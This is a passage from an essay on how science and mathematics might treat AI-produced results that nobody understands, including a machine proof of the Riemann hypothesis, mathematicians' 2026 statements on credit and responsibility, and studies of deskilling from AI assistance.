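A model from Google and Yale suggested that the drug silmitasertib could make tumours more visible to the immune system. So far, researchers have verified this effect only in laboratory cells, in combination with interferon. Clinical trials would be needed to verify that it works as a treatment.

If the combination succeeded in trials before anyone could explain why, Heidari and Mohseni's rules would let doctors prescribe it as a verified but unexplained treatment. Explaining it would be urgent, because a failure could harm patients. The model correctly predicted that the drug would need interferon, but doctors would have to understand the mechanism to know which other conditions it needed, and so which patients it might not help. Delegating the search was reasonable because people could test the result themselves. Regulators, doctors and patients would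 still have to decide whether the benefit was worth the side effects.

Several checkers have accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can explain most of it. Heidari and Mohseni split understanding into comprehension, critical assessment and the ability to continue without the machine. Rubinstein's guide helps readers comprehend the end of the argument. Experts can assess the formal statement but not the ideas that lead to it. Nobody has shown that a mathematician could reproduce the proof without a computer. The theorem should therefore be labelled "verified but not understood".

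Mathematicians can still use it. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, written li(x), by less than

√x · ln(x) / 8π

For x = 1,000,000 this limit is about 550, and the actual difference is about 130. With the new proof, the limit no longer depends on an unproved assumption, so it holds even for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them. The rule about dependence would mean very little extra work for number theorists, who have always said when a result assumes the Riemann hypothesis. They would only have to keep doing so until somebody could explain why the hypothesis is true.

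Part of the direction test is easy to meet, since people chose this problem more than a century ago and Alpöge can answer for the decision to pursue it. The delegation falls short on human understanding, at least for now. No one's life depends on getting the theorem sooner, so the argument that people will die if we wait doesn't excuse leaving it unexplained.

### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

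Gamburd would place the turning point for mathematics earlier, on the day mathematicians accept a proof that nobody can understand, by publishing it, giving it a prize and building on it. That day would matter much more than the day a machine produces such a proof. Gamburd compares such proofs to articles of faith, with the proof checker and the company that owns the prover taking over the authority of the medieval Church, and the company's mathematicians as the first members of a new clergy.

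The comparison works better for explanation than for truth, since anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the proof. But if only a company's private system could explain it, the company would control who got to learn why the theorem was true. Openly available systems that explained proofs well would remove much of this worry.

Refusing to accept the proof could mean declining to believe the theorem, which would be unreasonable given the evidence, or declining to reward a proof that comes without an explanation. Tao's rule that authors must be able to give an expert-level talk on a result before they publish it comes close to the second. Heidari and Mohseni would let the result into the record with a label. Other researchers could then openly cite and check what they are going to use anyway, but a label alone gives nobody much reason to explain the proof.

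People's reason to develop concepts and explain results has to come from how mathematicians give credit. Bessis argues that the profession has long rewarded people for proving theorems, even when the hard part was inventing the right concepts, and looked down on exposition. The mathematician G. H. Hardy called exposition, criticism and appreciation "work for second-rate minds". Rewarding only the proof did little harm when solving a famous problem usually required new concepts, because the same person did both. Now AI systems can get the credit for the theorem, and the people left to develop the concepts and explain the result will get very little.

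Bessis gives the example of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing. Volunteers had spent several years writing a formal version that others could reuse. Then the company Math Inc, which had drawn on their earlier work, announced that its system had finished a formal version. That version ran to 200,000 lines with no intelligible structure, and anyone who produced a better one would no longer get credit for being first. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people understand and a layer of "Mathslop", theorems known to be true from proofs that nobody has ever understood.

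In the same April essay, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but didn't expect it to happen exactly that way. The real proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

Bessis also accepts that machines will probably surpass people at organising mathematics, and thinks people will still want to understand the world. That case for a human role doesn't depend on AI doing anything badly. Tao's case partly depends on such a weakness. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, and wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a solution and more for absorbing it into the standard theory. One reason is that today's AI systems learned from theories that people had spent centuries putting in order. That reason would no longer hold if machines could put their own theories in order. Tao's other reason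 is that absorbing a result takes a broad consensus among mathematicians. A machine could write an excellent textbook, but mathematicians would still have to read it and decide whether to teach from it.

Some people want to reserve certain mathematical problems for humans, and Juhász thinks some of their arguments confuse the interests of mathematicians with the purpose of mathematics. Juhász asks us to imagine cancer researchers turning down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they valued what they learned from experiments. If the mathematical problems matter to the public, people shouldn't delay the answers. If they don't, it is hard to say why the public should pay for work on them.

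This is a strong argument against banning AI from a problem, but it has limits. Juhász is defending public understanding as well as public knowledge, and has in mind a "checkable, human-readable proof" whose techniques others can study. The quasi-Riemann proof has given people that, but the proof of the full hypothesis hasn't yet. Bessis sensibly suggests that spending $10 billion on computing would be rational if it helped to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, even if an explanation took another century or two. Bessis would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis, where most of the value lies in understanding why it holds.

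### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians made two large collective statements on these questions in 2026. One is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which sixteen people wrote and the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It came out in June and has more than 2,600 signatories. The declaration recommends that credit and responsibility stay with people, and that authors who use automated tools remain solely responsible for the correctness of their results. It also suggests that mathematical organisations could require people to describe the central arguments in any result that automated tools produce.

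The request that mathematicians work hard at attribution would matter less with better tools, because it is based on the "known limitations" of automated ones. AI systems had already become better at citing earlier work by October. The recommendation on responsibility would still apply however good the tools became, because it is about who has to answer for a mistake. The authors also worry that companies will steer mathematicians towards problems that suit automation, which is a concern about who decides what to study.

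On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which gained more than 7,000 signatures within a week. They argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies, by treating solved problems as the goal, could damage what mathematicians were trying to achieve. According to Liu Jia (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the medallists did not call for mathematicians to reject AI, which they thought could strengthen and speed up real research. But they warned that even correct and original ideas from AI need mathematicians to develop them, and said that mathematicians set students problems largely to build the students' abilities.

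Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of this but not with putting understanding first for everyone. Some mathematicians, Gowers wrote, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse. Gowers thinks it has been good to have both kinds. After an AI proves a theorem, someone who wants to know why it is true can still learn from the proof, but someone who wanted to be the one to prove it has lost the chance.

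Gowers also gives a good example of learning from a problem without solving it. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never a cube, which is a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Gowers noticed that the differences, 7, 19, 37 and 61, grow by 12, then 18, then 24, so the growth increases by six each time. The pattern didn't give a proof, but it helped Gowers understand such sequences much better when they came up later in lessons. Gowers recalled this about fifty years later, after becoming an exceptional mathematician, so the story is weak evidence of how most children learn.

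In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter agrees that AI companies have different goals from the ones the medallists describe, but adds that mathematicians have not pursued the medallists' goals very well either. The medallists called students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and Pachter says mathematicians have not nurtured either with great care. If he is right, protecting the present system from AI would not be enough to protect understanding.

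### Whether people could keep the role

Even if people ought to understand and check what machines discover, they may not have the time. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

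These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of hypotheses could just mean that they have more good ideas. Better AI critics and automated laboratories could also clear some of the backlog. The bottleneck might then move again, to the time people need to understand the results. If an expert needed a month to understand each of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October, understanding them all would take about 60 years of expert time. A superhuman explainer could greatly shorten that, which is one of the best reasons to want one.

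People also have to keep the necessary skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The assistant didn't save them a significant amount of time. Some of those who asked it about concepts, as well as using it to get code, did well on the quiz. But they chose to use it this way, so they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

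Experienced people may lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the system, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised experiment, so the fall may have had other causes, such as a change in the patients or the workload.

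None of these people were mathematicians trying to follow a proof, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from explaining a theorem. The studies still give reason to worry about the independent check. The skill most at risk in the programming experiment was finding faults, and people would need that skill to catch an AI system's mistakes.

Science has always lost some skills. Few researchers, for example, can do by hand what their statistical software does. But Heidari and Mohseni argue that in the past the knowledge usually passed to other people, such as the specialists who built the tools, and that people still judged the results. AI could take over both the work and the judging, leaving nobody who knows how to do either.

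They propose that new researchers work without AI on the parts of research that build skill until they are competent, and then use it more freely. Doctoral programmes would test them with oral examinations, live analyses and critiques of unfamiliar work. This fits the evidence from students, who learned least when they could ask an AI system for the answer. The proposal may need adjusting, though, because an AI tutor that explains well could help new researchers become competent sooner.

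Continuing to train people who can evaluate AI systems would be expensive. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may save money by hiring fewer students and buying more computing. Output would rise at first, and the shortage of people able to evaluate the AI systems would appear only years later. Jeannot gives no hiring figures showing that this has begun. But a laboratory that trained its students slowly would publish less than its rivals. For this reason, Heidari and Mohseni want funders to count mentoring time as a legitimate research cost, and universities to judge supervisors by what their former students go on to do.
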